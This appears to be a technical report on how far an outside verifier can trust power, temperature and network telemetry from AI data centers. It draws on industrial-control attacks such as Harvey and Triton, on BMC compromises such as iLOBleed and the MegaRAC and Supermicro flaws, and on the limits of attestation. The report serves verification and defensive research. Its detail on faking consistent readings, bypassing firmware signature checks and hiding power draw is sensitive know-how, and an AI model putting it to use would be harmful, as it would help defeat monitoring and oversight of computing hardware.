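Harvey overcomes this weakness by simulating the equipment. *Hey, My Malware Knows Physics!* (Garcia, Brasser and colleagues, 2017) describes the prototype, which runs in a PLC's firmware, the built-in software beneath the control program. There it can change both outgoing commands and incoming readings. When the control program issues a command, Harvey can send the equipment a different one. It then uses a physical model to calculate how the sensors would have responded to the original command, and passes those values to the control program and the operator. In the generator example, the display would show output falling to 80 megawatts as expected, regardless of the generator's actual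 output.

One model produces all the simulated readings, so they can be consistent with each other and with the operator's commands. The researchers demonstrated this on a commercial Allen-Bradley PLC connected to a laboratory power grid. An attacker at a real site would need a sufficiently accurate model of that site, and readings from an instrument that reported through another device could still contradict the simulation.

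### Triton

In 2017 attackers reached the controllers of the safety instrumented system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, which shuts the plant down automatically during a dangerous fault. The malware, known as Triton, could change what the controllers did. An attacker could have used it to prevent a shutdown, leaving the plant without its last automatic protection even if every reading on the operators' screens was accurate.

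FireEye's report on the incident, *Attackers Deploy New ICS Attack Framework "TRITON"* (2017), explains how the attack was discovered. Each controller ran its program on redundant processors and compared the copies. When the comparison failed, some controllers went into their safe state and the process stopped, which led the owner to investigate. Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the response, said in a 2019 conference talk that nobody had suspected an attack after an earlier shutdown, in June.

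There is no public evidence that the attackers behind Triton falsified any readings. The case is relevant because they reached a system that engineers had added as an independent safeguard. They failed because their changes disturbed the controllers, and nobody knows how long they could have stayed there with better code.

### The 2026 attacks on exposed controllers

The best public account of the 2026 attacks is the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory from seven US agencies, published in April and updated in July. The victims included water, energy and local government organisations. The attackers changed or deleted parts of the controllers' programs and manipulated the data on operators' displays. In a few cases this disrupted operations and cost the victims money.

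At one site, the attackers loaded a program that kept the controller's ordinary functions but overrode the instructions that held the equipment within safe limits. The agencies also found changes that disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without any warning to the operators.

Disabling an alarm is easier than faking a reading, because the attacker doesn't have to imitate normal data. Operators who watch many values depend on alarms to direct their attention, so they may assume that all is well when no alarm sounds. But the true reading may still be on the screen, unless the attacker also alters the display.

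At some of these sites the attackers could do both, since the same controllers ran the alarms and supplied the displays. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adds that victims reported that their sensors had been tampered with through software. However, the advisory's description of the damage doesn't give the false values or show that they agreed with one another, so it is evidence that displays were altered at real sites, but only weak evidence that the faking was coordinated.

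Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), from the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that the group CyberAv3ngers defaced screens in 2023 with messages that no operator could miss. More recently, it has manipulated safety controls. It targeted organisations in Britain and the United States. The group probably used ordinary engineering software, according to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), so its network traffic could have passed for authorised work.

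A wave of attacks on American water utilities in late July 2026 involved less concealment. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) says that attackers changed the controllers' network addresses and passwords, which locked staff out. Operators can tell that something is wrong when a screen goes blank, whereas false readings reassure them. Utilities in at least seven states reported incidents, and the effects included flooding and loss of water pressure. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July* describes the attribution as uncertain.

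At least one organisation caught a less obvious change during that wave, when its staff noticed discrepancies in the control logic across several sites and then found altered programs. The FBI recommends comparing each running program with a known good copy. As Stuxnet showed, this check works only if the engineer's computer is clean.

### Which cases faked several readings?

| Case | What changed | Check at risk | Real site? | How it came to light |
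|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast16 | Calculated pressures | Repeating the calculation on a nearby computer | Probably, but nobody has identified one | A leaked file and an uploaded sample |
| IRONGATE | Data sent to a display and to a PLC | Watching the display | No, simulation only | Researchers searching uploaded files |
| Triton | Safety controllers | Automatic shutdown | Yes | The controllers stopped the process |
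| Harvey | Commands and sensor readings passing through a PLC | Watching the display, including its response to commands | No, laboratory only | Its makers published it |
| 2026 attacks | Displays, control programs, shutdown and alarm logic | Watching the display and waiting for alarms | Yes | Work with victims, some of whom had suffered disruption |

Harvey is the only one of the five designed to keep several simulated readings consistent with a changing process. IRONGATE could replay whatever data passed through one software component, but only to a display in a test environment. fast16 altered single outputs without keeping related ones consistent. At the real sites, attackers mostly interfered with safety functions, and doing so can cause serious damage without a convincing set of false readings.

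In every case that involved a real target, an outsider was acting against the owner, so none of them shows what an owner with full control of the equipment and years to prepare could hide from an inspector.

### Why the known cases give no rate

This list leaves out any attack that was successfully concealed, so we can't conclude from its short length that coordinated faking is rare.

If attackers have carried out N concealed attacks, each with a probability d of becoming public, the expected number of known cases is N × d. Four known cases would fit, for example, five attacks with an 80% chance of exposure or 200 attacks with a 2% chance. We can't tell from the four cases alone which is closer to the truth.

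Better deceptions are also less likely to be exposed. An attack that floods a building gets reported, while one that makes machines wear out early may be mistaken for poor maintenance. Clumsy attacks will therefore be overrepresented among known cases, and the table doesn't show how common each method is in practice. Triton became public because its code disrupted the controllers it was meant to subvert, and fast16 became public because someone stole and published NSA files that mentioned it.

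Discovery can also take a long time. No one publicly described fast16 until about 21 years after it was built. If other attacks take half as long to become public, most of those from the past decade are still unknown.

The difficulty of such attacks and the motives of attackers give some reason to think that the true number is small. Vikram Thakur of Symantec told Zero Day that fast16 required a "massive" amount of expertise and effort, and few organisations could match it. Many attackers also want their victims to notice, as the people who defaced screens in 2023 plainly did. Estimating an actual rate would take different evidence, such as inspecting randomly chosen controllers with clean tools and separate instruments, whether or not anyone suspected a problem.

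## How do power, temperature and network readings leave an AI server?

At Natanz, operators received pressures and valve positions from up to six cascades through one controller. Power, temperature and network readings leave an AI server by several routes, and no single device in the data center carries as large a share of what operators see. But some of these routes join inside the server, and most end in the same management software.

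NVIDIA's DGX GB200 rack is a useful example because its manuals are public. The *DGX GB200 User Guide* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a rack with 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the most widely used kind of AI chip, in 18 flat servers called compute trays. Each tray has four GPUs and two main processors. Nine switch trays connect the GPUs to one another, and power shelves feed the whole rack, which draws about 120 kilowatts. Liquid cools the processors, and fans cool the rest. NVIDIA recommends the same management software for its newer GB300 and Vera Rubin racks, so their readings probably follow similar routes.

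### Sensors and the BMC

To find out how a GPU measures its own power, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, took several cards apart. The current flows through a very small resistor, and a monitoring chip measures the voltage across it. That voltage gives the current, and the current gives the power:

power = supply voltage × (voltage across the resistor ÷ resistance)

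One card had 5-milliohm resistors. A voltage of 50 millivolts across one of them means a current of 10 amperes, or 120 watts at 12 volts. The result is accurate only if the assumed resistance is. Overclocking enthusiasts have bypassed the resistor to make a card's power reading too low, so that the card exceeds its normal power limit. The card's firmware is unchanged and its arithmetic is correct, but the resistance it assumes is now wrong.

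The processors, memory, network cards and air intake have temperature sensors, and each fan has a speed sensor. The baseboard management controller (BMC) collects many of these readings, although its main purpose is to let administrators manage the server remotely. It has its own software and network port, and it works even when the server is switched off. Administrators use it to see the server's screen, change how the server starts and install firmware, according to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*. In a GB200 tray, a second management controller shares the work.

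Oxide, a company that builds servers by the rack, wires its temperature sensors and fan controls only to a separate small processor, which it calls the service processor. Oxide has written that if the main processor crashes, something else has to keep the fans running or cut the power before the hardware overheats.

Oxide also follows a rule it calls "single source of truth", under which only one component observes each quantity and everything else must get the value from that component. The rule prevents two screens from showing different temperatures for the same part. It also means that a verifier can't catch a false value by comparing it with a separate reading from another component in the server.

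### Two ways out of the server

A reading can leave the server in-band, through the main processor's software, or out-of-band, through the BMC. On the in-band route, the GPU's driver passes readings to a software library called NVML, and monitoring programs on the server get them from there. On the out-of-band route, the BMC sends readings over a separate management network.

El-Haj-Mahmoud and Lewis, in *Out-of-band telemetry on Arm Neoverse based servers*, describe a prototype that shows where the routes divide:

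1. Sensors on the main processor chip measure quantities such as temperature and voltage.
2. A small control processor on the same chip collects the samples.
3. A second control processor passes them to the BMC.
4. The BMC publishes them on the management network.
5. A collecting program decodes them and stores them in a database, from which a dashboard draws graphs.

At the second step, the first control processor can also give the same data to the operating system, an arrangement El-Haj-Mahmoud and Lewis call "identical payloads, two paths". Comparing the two outputs could reveal a change made by the operating system or the BMC, but not a false value that the control processor had sent both ways, since both outputs are copies of one measurement.

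Two standards cover much of the traffic on the management network. The older is the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), a set of commands for reading sensors and controlling servers remotely. The newer is Redfish, from the industry standards body DMTF, in which a program sends a web request to an address on the BMC and receives structured text. Current machines, such as Lenovo's GB300 rack, support both.

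In an example from NVIDIA's *Redfish API*, one reply about a GPU gives its power as 64.342 watts, its temperature as 45.5 °C and its total energy use so far. It also includes the GPU's power limit, which an administrator can change with another request. The power and temperature readings come from different sensors, but the BMC's software puts them into one message.

The list of Redfish readings for the GB200 is much longer. The *Mission Control Manual* (NVIDIA, 2025) lists each GPU's power and temperature, how busy its arithmetic units are, and how fast it exchanges data with other GPUs, along with fan speeds and leak detector readings. The list is only indicative, because the available readings change with the firmware. Power, temperature and network readings for the GPUs in a tray can all leave through one BMC, which makes it the closest equivalent in the rack to the controller at Natanz.

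*Accessing Onboard Server Sensors for Energy Efficiency in Data Centers* (Herrlin, 2021) generally recommends built-in sensors over separate ones, because every server already has them and separate sensors cost money to buy and install. This is sensible advice for an owner who wants to save energy, but not for a verifier who doubts the host. Herrlin also finds no real alternative to the server's own figure for how busy its main processor is.

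### From the rack to the building

The power shelves convert the building's alternating current into direct current at about 50 volts. Each shelf holds six power supplies and has its own management controller, which reports over Redfish without going through any compute tray. Supermicro's *33kW Power Shelf* has the same arrangement. The controller described in Oxide's *Power Shelf and Controller* measures the power of the whole rack and can switch off individual supplies and update their firmware. Other racks use older methods, such as the one in *Open Rack V3 Modbus Communication Spec* (2021) from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. There, the shelf connects to a rack monitor over Modbus, a protocol from industrial control.

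NVIDIA prints the readings from one nearly idle GB200 rack, which show how these sources compare in practice:

| Reading | Power |
|---|---|
| All 72 GPUs | 11.6 kW |
| All main processors | 1.6 kW |
| Output of the eight power shelves, added together | 27.5 kW |
| Input to the eight power shelves, added together | 28.8 kW |

The shelves lose about 1.4 kW in converting the current. Another 14 kW leaves the shelves but doesn't appear in the processors' readings. Switches, network cards, fans and storage must account for much of it, but the overview gives the power of all nine switch trays as 0 watts. It also gives their temperature as 0 °C, so these are probably missing values rather than measurements. More than half of the rack's power has no itemised explanation, even though nobody was trying to deceive anyone.

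The coolant distribution unit pumps liquid to the racks to remove their heat. In another of NVIDIA's examples, liquid enters a rack at 26.0 °C and leaves at 30.8 °C, flowing at 70.9 litres a minute. These readings go to the building management system, the software that runs the building's power and cooling. The customer supplies this system, and NVIDIA places it on the industrial side of the data center, apart from the computing side. The system publishes values to a message server, where NVIDIA's software collects them. A typical message contains only a value and a timestamp.

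The leak sensors are also divided between the two systems, with the BMC reading those inside a tray and the building system reading those along the pipes.

Network readings leave the server by separate routes. Network cards and switches count the data they handle, and separate programs collect the counts. NVIDIA's UFM does this for the InfiniBand network that joins racks, and its NetQ does it for Ethernet and for NVLink, the connection between GPUs. Some network cards also have their own BMC, which reports the card's temperatures and whether each link is working, according to NVIDIA's *BMC Sensor Data*.

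Many operators want all these readings on one screen, and data-center management software combines the computing and building readings. Standards are also moving toward combining them. DMTF's *Redfish Power Distribution* (2025) extends Redfish to shelves of backup batteries. AAP's *Delivering an Open Data Center Ecosystem for AI* reports that in April 2026 the Open Compute Project approved new methods for gathering telemetry from computing and building equipment in real time. This is convenient for operators, but fewer readings will travel separately.

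### Where the readings meet

The table follows a GB200-type rack. The last column names the first place where a reading joins others.

| Reading | Sensor | First device to turn it into a number | Firmware or software that can alter it | System that collects it | Who controls that system | Where it meets other rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU power | Resistor on the GPU's board | Monitoring chip and microcontroller | GPU firmware, then the driver or BMC firmware | Server software and BMC | Host, or a tenant who owns the server | GPU firmware, **tray BMC** |
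| GPU temperature | Sensor in the GPU | GPU | GPU firmware, then the driver or BMC firmware | Server software and BMC | Host or tenant | GPU firmware, **tray BMC** |
| Traffic between GPUs | Counters at both ends of the link | GPU and switch chip | GPU, BMC and switch firmware | BMC and network software | Host or tenant | GPU firmware, **tray BMC**, **network software** |
| Tray power | Sensor at the tray's power input | Power-input controller | BMC firmware | BMC | Host or tenant | **Tray BMC** |
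| Fan speed | Sensor in each fan | Fan controller or BMC | BMC firmware | BMC | Host or tenant | **Tray BMC** |
| Rack power | Sensors in the power supplies | Power supply | Power supply and shelf controller firmware | Cluster management software | Host or tenant | **Cluster management software** |
| Power of the supply circuit | Meter outside the rack | Meter | Meter firmware and building software | Building management system | Host | **Building management system** |
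| Coolant temperature and flow | Sensors in the pipes | Cooling controller | Cooling firmware and building software | Building management system | Host | **Building management system** |
| Traffic between racks | Counters in network cards and switches | Card or switch chip | Card and switch firmware | Network software | Host or tenant | **Network software** |

Only some of these readings pass through the tray's BMC. Rack power, circuit power, coolant readings and the switches' counts of network traffic do not, and GPU readings can bypass it by leaving through the server's software. A compromised BMC could therefore falsify the tray's own readings, but the power shelf would still report how much power it had supplied.

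Traffic between GPUs offers a similar check. The GPU's count of the data it sent should roughly match the switch's count of what arrived. The two counts come from different chips, so someone hiding a transfer would have to alter both.

In a colocation data center, tenants keep their own servers in someone else's building, and Herrlin notes that they may refuse the building's operator access to them. The tenant then controls the readings in the upper rows of the table, and the operator controls the building's readings. When one company owns both the servers and the building, it controls both sets of readings.

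All these readings can be collected in NVIDIA's cluster management program, Base Command Manager. It connects to the compute trays, switch trays and power shelves over one management network and receives the building's data from the message server. Anyone who controlled this program could make its screens show whatever they liked. A verifier could avoid this by querying each device directly, but only if the devices themselves still reported accurate readings.

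The program's administrative powers are a bigger concern. In NVIDIA's example, it has an administrator's password for the power shelf controllers. It also manages firmware for the trays, and the manual has a section on power shelf firmware. Power shelves and trays report separately, but this one program may be able to reconfigure both, much as Langner believes one controller could reconfigure the pressure controllers at Natanz. How much damage that could do depends on whether the devices accept altered firmware, and researchers have repeatedly found BMCs that do.

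### How accurate are built-in power readings?

Yang and colleagues tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs and compared about 20 of them with an external meter. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the readings were accurate to within 5 watts. The researchers found the error was usually within 5% of the power drawn, or up to 35 watts for a chip drawing 700 watts. They attribute it mainly to small variations in the resistors. If a resistor's true resistance is 5% below the assumed value, every reading will be about 5% too low.

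Each card's error was consistent. On one model, the relationship between the card's readings and the meter's was almost perfectly linear. A card that reads 4% low today should therefore read 4% low next month, so a verifier could measure the error once and correct for it, provided nobody changed the card or its firmware.

Measurement timing causes larger errors than the resistors do. On the A100 and H100, two widely used AI chips, the standard instantaneous power reading was an average over only 25 of every 100 milliseconds, so it missed whatever the chip did in the other 75. On an A100, the reported power for the same short program ranged from 80 to 200 watts. For a load that repeated every 100 milliseconds, the random error in measured energy reached 30%. Adding short delays, so that the sensor sampled different parts of the cycle, reduced this error to below 5%.

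Ordinary software could not easily hide activity in this gap, because Yang and colleagues found no way for a user to control when the sampling starts or to synchronise with it. That finding may not apply to someone who could change the firmware. It also dates from 2023, and newer chips may sample differently.

Researchers work around slow readings. *Kareus* (2026) repeats each piece of work for five seconds because NVIDIA's readings refresh only about every 100 milliseconds. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses the GPU's running total of energy because its power readings are one-second averages. Slow sampling matters less over long periods. On a GB200, *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) tested an efficiency measure that depends on the chip's clock speed. Sampling every 30 seconds instead of every second added less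 than 0.22 percentage points of error over 50 minutes.

*Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues, 2026) compared sensors on AMD's chips with sensors on the circuit boards of two supercomputer systems. Product tests had found the board sensors accurate to within 5% on one system and 1% on the other. The board sensors read slightly higher than the chip sensors because they measure power before its final voltage conversion. On one system, two of every four chips also shared a supply with a network card, which added about 30 watts to their readings.

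McDaniel and colleagues also point out that requesting a reading does not make the sensor take one. The software returns the latest value it has, so a quick reply may repeat an old measurement. The chip and board sensors were separate, but the researchers read both through the server's operating system. Comparing the two was a good test of accuracy, but it would be a weak test for faked readings, because a compromised operating system could fake both.

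*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) cites a 99% correlation between Intel's built-in readings for main processors and external measurements. This doesn't establish that the readings are accurate, since a sensor that always read 10% low would also correlate perfectly. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) treats built-in GPU readings as the true values, after checking two devices against meters at the wall. It notes that external meters are more accurate but hard to install across large clusters.

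Meters that nobody has tampered with can also disagree because they measure different things. The power shelves in GB300 racks store energy to smooth out sudden changes in demand. In a test that trained a language model, NVIDIA found that this cut peak demand on the grid by 30%. A meter outside the rack and the sensors on the chips should therefore give different readings for short periods, and a verifier who expected them to match would raise false alarms.

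All this error leaves room for small lies, but how much room depends on how the errors combine. Suppose that a site has 10,000 GPUs that each draw 700 watts, or 7 megawatts in total. If every card reported 5% too little, the readings would hide 350 kilowatts, enough to run 500 more GPUs. Honest errors that differ randomly from card to card would mostly cancel out. If they had a standard deviation of 2.5%, for example, the standard deviation of the total would be

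2.5% ÷ √10,000 = 0.025%

This is less than 2 kilowatts, or the power of about three GPUs. A verifier who accepts a 5% error on one card should therefore accept a far smaller percentage error on the total. Yang and colleagues saw no clear pattern by model or manufacturer, which suggests that errors vary from card to card, but they caution that the errors may not cancel out. A batch of similar resistors or one line of firmware could push thousands of readings in the same direction. The readings alone would not show which was the cause, so the verifier would need at least one meter of known accuracy that the host could not adjust.

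## How far can a baseboard management controller be trusted?

The readings from every GPU in a server tray can leave through one baseboard management controller (BMC), so a verifier who uses them depends on that BMC's software. BMC software has a poor security record. Attackers have taken over BMCs at real sites, and one implant made them display a false firmware version. None of the best-documented cases includes a false power or temperature reading, although a compromised BMC would have the access to produce one.

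### The iLOBleed implant

The server maker HPE calls its BMC Integrated Lights-Out, or iLO. In December 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, malware that hid in the firmware of iLO 4. According to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* (2021), Amnpardaz had investigated several incidents at Iranian organisations since 2020. The attackers used the malware to wipe servers' disks repeatedly. Reinstalling the operating system didn't remove it, because a BMC keeps its firmware in its own memory chip.

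Updating the firmware should have removed the iLOBleed implant, but the implant silently blocked updates. SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers* quotes Amnpardaz's finding that administrators saw the usual success messages, log entries and new version number, although no update had happened. Stuxnet had similarly shown engineers a clean copy of a code block it had infected, so in both cases people were relying on a compromised system's own output to check that system.

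The imitation's one visible fault was that the implant didn't copy HPE's redesigned iLO login page. *The iLOBleed Implant*, by the firmware security company Eclypsium, describes an infected controller that displayed its version as 2.55 on the login page from version 2.30. Amnpardaz warned that attackers might fix this in future.

It is unclear how the attackers first got in. HPE (2022) linked the implant to a flaw in iLO 4 that it had patched in 2017, and said the newer iLO 5 was unaffected. Eclypsium thinks iLO 5 systems could still be at risk if an attacker can reinstall old firmware. Both statements can be true if HPE meant only that flaw, but a patch gives limited protection if the machine still accepts unpatched firmware.

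### AMI MegaRAC

Many server makers buy their BMC firmware from the American company AMI. NVIDIA's security researchers examined an AMI firmware package without its source code, and reported finding 18 flaws and writing working exploits for nine. The flaws ranged from poor password handling to memory errors, one of which let an attacker run code before logging in.

The researchers used the BMC to get into the server's main operating system without a password. They also showed they could turn off Secure Boot, which is supposed to let only approved software start. NVIDIA helped AMI patch the flaws and doesn't report any attacks that used them. The researchers presented the work in 2023.

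In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed another flaw, CVE-2024-54085, in AMI's MegaRAC firmware. The BMC accepted certain requests without a password if they seemed to come from its own server, and a remote attacker could forge such requests. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* says that this gave the attacker full administrative access, including the ability to replace firmware. SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* says that the flaw resembled one Eclypsium had disclosed in 2023.

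*CVE-2024-54085* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database lists MegaRAC 12 before version 12.7 and MegaRAC 13 before version 13.5 as affected, along with several NetApp products. AMI released patches on 11 March 2025.

On 25 June 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, citing evidence of active exploitation. Federal agencies had until 16 July to fix it or stop using the product. Eclypsium says this was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. The listing is good evidence that somebody used the flaw, but CISA named no victim or attacker and the listing doesn't show how often the flaw was used or for what purpose.

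### Supermicro's firmware checks

Signed firmware is the usual protection against implants. The manufacturer calculates a hash of the firmware, a short value that changes if any part of the firmware changes, and signs the hash with a private key. The BMC checks the signature on each update with the matching public key and rejects the update if the check fails.

On some Supermicro boards, the uploaded file contained a table listing which parts of the file the BMC should include in the hash. An attacker could change both the firmware and the table, and the signature would still be valid. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025), written for the security company Binarly, describes the flaw. An attacker with administrative access to the BMC could use it to install altered firmware that survived restarts and gave control of the whole server.

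Supermicro needed three rounds of fixes. It released the first in January 2025, after NVIDIA's researchers found the original flaw. In September, Binarly disclosed a way around that fix (CVE-2025-7937) and a similar flaw in other products (CVE-2025-6198), and Supermicro credited it with both findings. Binarly then got around the new fixes too, and Supermicro released a third set in January 2026.

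*Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) reviewed the third set of fixes on two boards and concluded that they worked. However, Supermicro had not replaced its signing keys, and on one board the new check ran inside the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an attacker who already controlled that system might be able to bypass it. Researchers carried out all the public demonstrations. CISA's assessment of CVE-2025-6198, included in MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025), lists exploitation as "none".

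### The 2026 survey

HD Moore, the founder of the security company runZero, presented the broadest recent survey, *Lights Out*, at the Black Hat security conference in 2026. He used AI models to help examine firmware from 40 makers and confirmed 123 flaws, nine of them critical. Most required a valid login to exploit, but four sequences of flaws in three makers' software gave administrator access without one.

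Moore also scanned BMCs and similar management devices on the public internet and in a sample of corporate networks:

| Measure | Public internet | Corporate networks |
|---|---|---|
| Devices in the scan | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| Easy to attack without a password, through flaws already known | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
| The same, with the new flaws included | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |
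| Gave out data that helps an attacker guess a password | 23,288 (18.6%) | 61,817 (47.4%) |

About 22% of the internet devices were probably decoys set up to attract attackers. Moore left them in the total but didn't test them. Without them, the share that was easy to attack would be about 29%, almost the same as on corporate networks. Neither group is a sample of AI data centers, which may have newer equipment and better isolation.

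The last row of the table reflects a design weakness in IPMI, the older of the two main management standards. IPMI requires the BMC to send a value calculated from the password before the other side has proved it knows the password. An attacker can then test guesses on another computer, with no limit on failed attempts. Researchers published this problem in 2013. In Network World, Plumb (2026) reports a separate count of more than 36,000 exposed BMCs with an IPMI flaw that also dates from 2013. Moore recommends turning IPMI off and using only the newer standard, Redfish, although he found flaws in Redfish software too.

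The new findings are not all equally well supported. Moore's team tested on nine physical servers from two makers and relied on emulation or code analysis for much of the rest. His evidence of real attacks comes from earlier cases such as iLOBleed and the AMI flaw.

Fixes depend on each manufacturer. Moore's team had drafted 35 advisories for eight of them. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* (2026) names products from HPE, Dell, Supermicro and AMI among those affected, and says the company will withhold technical details until the disclosure process ends. It also lists OpenBMC, open-source firmware that Moore says NVIDIA and the largest cloud companies use. In September, todb's runZero post *Lights Out* (2026) disclosed critical flaws in how OpenBMC handles IPMI.

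### What a compromised BMC could do to evidence

A BMC reads sensors, changes the server's settings and keeps a log of events. An attacker who controls it could therefore alter a reading, change the equipment that produced it and delete the record of having done so. The evidence for each of these abilities varies:

| Action | Best evidence |
|---|---|
| Display a false firmware version and false update logs | Real attacks with iLOBleed |
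| Wipe the server's disks repeatedly | Real attacks with iLOBleed |
| Enter the server's operating system and turn off Secure Boot | NVIDIA's tests |
| Run altered firmware that survives a restart | Binarly's tests on Supermicro boards |
| Change a GPU's power limit | An ordinary function for administrators |
| Clear the event log | An ordinary function, often open to accounts below administrator |
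| Report false power or temperature readings | Inferred from the BMC's privileges |

The inference in the last row is fairly safe. The BMC's software converts a sensor's output into the number it reports, so altered software could report a different number, just as iLOBleed substituted a version number. Keeping many false numbers consistent with each other and with the power shelf's separate reading would be harder.

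Clearing a log leaves a gap that an inspector might notice. Sending each entry to another machine as soon as it's recorded protects the entries already sent, but can't recover an event that the compromised BMC never recorded.

Moore's findings also make it less useful to compare the readings sent through a server's operating system with those sent through its BMC. On OpenBMC, a program with full control of the operating system can obtain administrator rights over the BMC without a password, unless the operator has turned on a filter. Researchers have also read and written a server's memory from its BMC on some older HPE models. An attacker who controls one route may therefore be able to reach the other, in which case matching readings would be weak evidence that either set is accurate.

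### What a valid attestation proves

Signed firmware controls what someone can install. A hardware root of trust, a small piece of hardware with a key or code that later software can't change, also checks the first program that runs when the BMC powers up. That program should check the next, and so on.

The chain of checks has to cover all the software that the BMC loads at startup. On one of the Supermicro boards that Ivanov studied, the root of trust checked only the bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system. The BMC therefore ran an operating system that Binarly had altered.

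Attestation lets an outsider learn the result of such checks. As each program starts, the chip adds the program's hash to a running record:

Mᵢ = H(Mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(codeᵢ))

Here codeᵢ is the i-th program to start, H is the hash function, ‖ joins two values, and M₀ is a fixed starting value. Later software can add to the record but can't remove anything from it. The verifier sends a new random number each time, and the chip signs it together with the final value of M, so the host can't reuse an old answer. The verifier then compares M with the value the approved firmware should produce.

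A signed record of the firmware that started is much stronger evidence than a version number on a screen. iLOBleed could display any version number, but it could not have produced a correctly signed record of firmware that had never started. The servers it infected, however, had no hardware root of trust for the BMC.

If the hardware and its key are sound, a valid attestation proves that a particular chip started the approved programs and responded after the verifier's request, but not that the programs are free of flaws. A BMC with unpatched MegaRAC firmware could correctly attest that it was running genuine AMI code, and an attacker could still use CVE-2024-54085 to log in. Anything the attacker did in memory after startup would leave the startup measurement M unchanged.

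Attestation may also leave out a controller's settings. Moore found that some controllers accepted an unsigned configuration file that could make them run added code at every start, without any change to the firmware. Attestation that covered only the firmware would have missed this.

A false signal can also reach an uncompromised controller. Some overclockers bypass a GPU's power-sensing resistor. If the bypass halved the resistance, a card drawing 120 watts would report 60. The attestation would still be valid, because every program would still be genuine.

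Components can also mislead the BMC digitally. Moore describes an internal connection over which the BMC requests information about power supplies, network cards and GPUs from the components themselves. The controllers he examined required no credentials from a component beyond being attached to that connection. A counterfeit part could therefore send false information to a BMC that was working properly. Signing the readings would not help, because the BMC would sign the false values.

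Attestation also covers only the chips that respond. It doesn't show which building a chip is in, and it can't reveal a server that the host has left off the list.

### When the host controls the BMC

Fixing every one of these flaws would protect an honest host from intruders, but it would hardly restrict a dishonest host, which already has the powers that the flaws gave to outsiders.

The security record still matters because it affects how the verifier should interpret a false reading. If many BMCs are easy to attack, a host caught with false data can plausibly blame an intruder, and will sometimes be right. An agreement that required prompt patching would make that excuse less convincing.

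A signature on firmware shows that the holder of a key approved it, and a large operator that builds its own version of OpenBMC may hold the key itself. The operator could write firmware that subtracts 5% from every power reading, then sign it. The attestation would correctly identify this as the operator's approved firmware. To detect the subtraction, the verifier would have to study the source code, build the firmware independently and check that its hash matched the attested one. If a manufacturer held the key instead, the verifier would have to consider whether the operator's government could force the manufacturer to sign such firmware.

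The host also has physical access to the machines, which many security designs assume an attacker lacks. For example, AMD's SEV-SNP protects a cloud customer's virtual machines from the cloud provider's software. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3033, August 2026* (2026) describes a flaw that could let an attacker run code on the AMD security processor. The flaw could be exposed again by rolling the firmware back to a version from before a 2024 patch. The attack requires physical access, so it falls outside the threats SEV-SNP is meant to resist, though AMD is providing extra protection anyway. A verifier who suspects the host can't accept that limit, although a cloud customer might.

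*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes extending attestation to a whole data center. Processors, GPUs and network chips can already attest to their identity and firmware. Confidential computing, which runs programs in a protected area of a chip, can prove which code is running there. Aarne would connect these tools and add verifiable entry controls and tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could access. A host might then be able to prove the general design of its AI model without revealing the weights.

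The cameras and entry controls could show somebody opening a server to alter a resistor, but not a change made before the server arrived, so the verifier would also need to inspect a sample of the equipment. Aarne says that the whole system still needs research and development, and that much of the existing technology lacks standards. Without precise standards, governments would struggle to write such checks into an agreement.

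## Can false readings obey the laws of physics?

A compromised controller can report any number, but physics limits which readings can be true together. If a cable's meter shows 100 kilowatts going to two racks and the racks' own meters add up to 80, at least one meter is wrong. Power companies have used such checks since at least the 1970s. The checks are good at finding broken meters but much weaker against someone who can alter several meters at once, because that person can choose false readings that fit together as well as the true ones did.

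### State estimation and the residual test

A power company's meters don't measure everything of interest, and each one is slightly inaccurate. The control center therefore combines all the readings with a model of the grid to estimate the grid's state, a set of quantities from which the others follow. Engineers call this state estimation. In its simplest form, the model is

z = Hx + e

Here x lists the n state variables, z the m meter readings, and e the measurement errors. The matrix H has one row per meter and gives the reading each meter should show in any state. There are usually more meters than state variables, so the readings overlap and can be checked against each other.

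A feed cable that supplies two racks is a small example. (The numbers are invented.) The state is the power drawn by each rack, x₁ and x₂, and there are three meters:

feed meter = x₁ + x₂ + error
rack 1 meter = x₁ + error
rack 2 meter = x₂ + error

If the racks draw 60 and 40 kW, the meters read about 100, 60 and 40 kW. The estimate is the pair of loads that minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the three readings and the values those loads would produce, with more weight on more accurate meters. The residual is the gap that remains between the readings and the values the estimate would produce.

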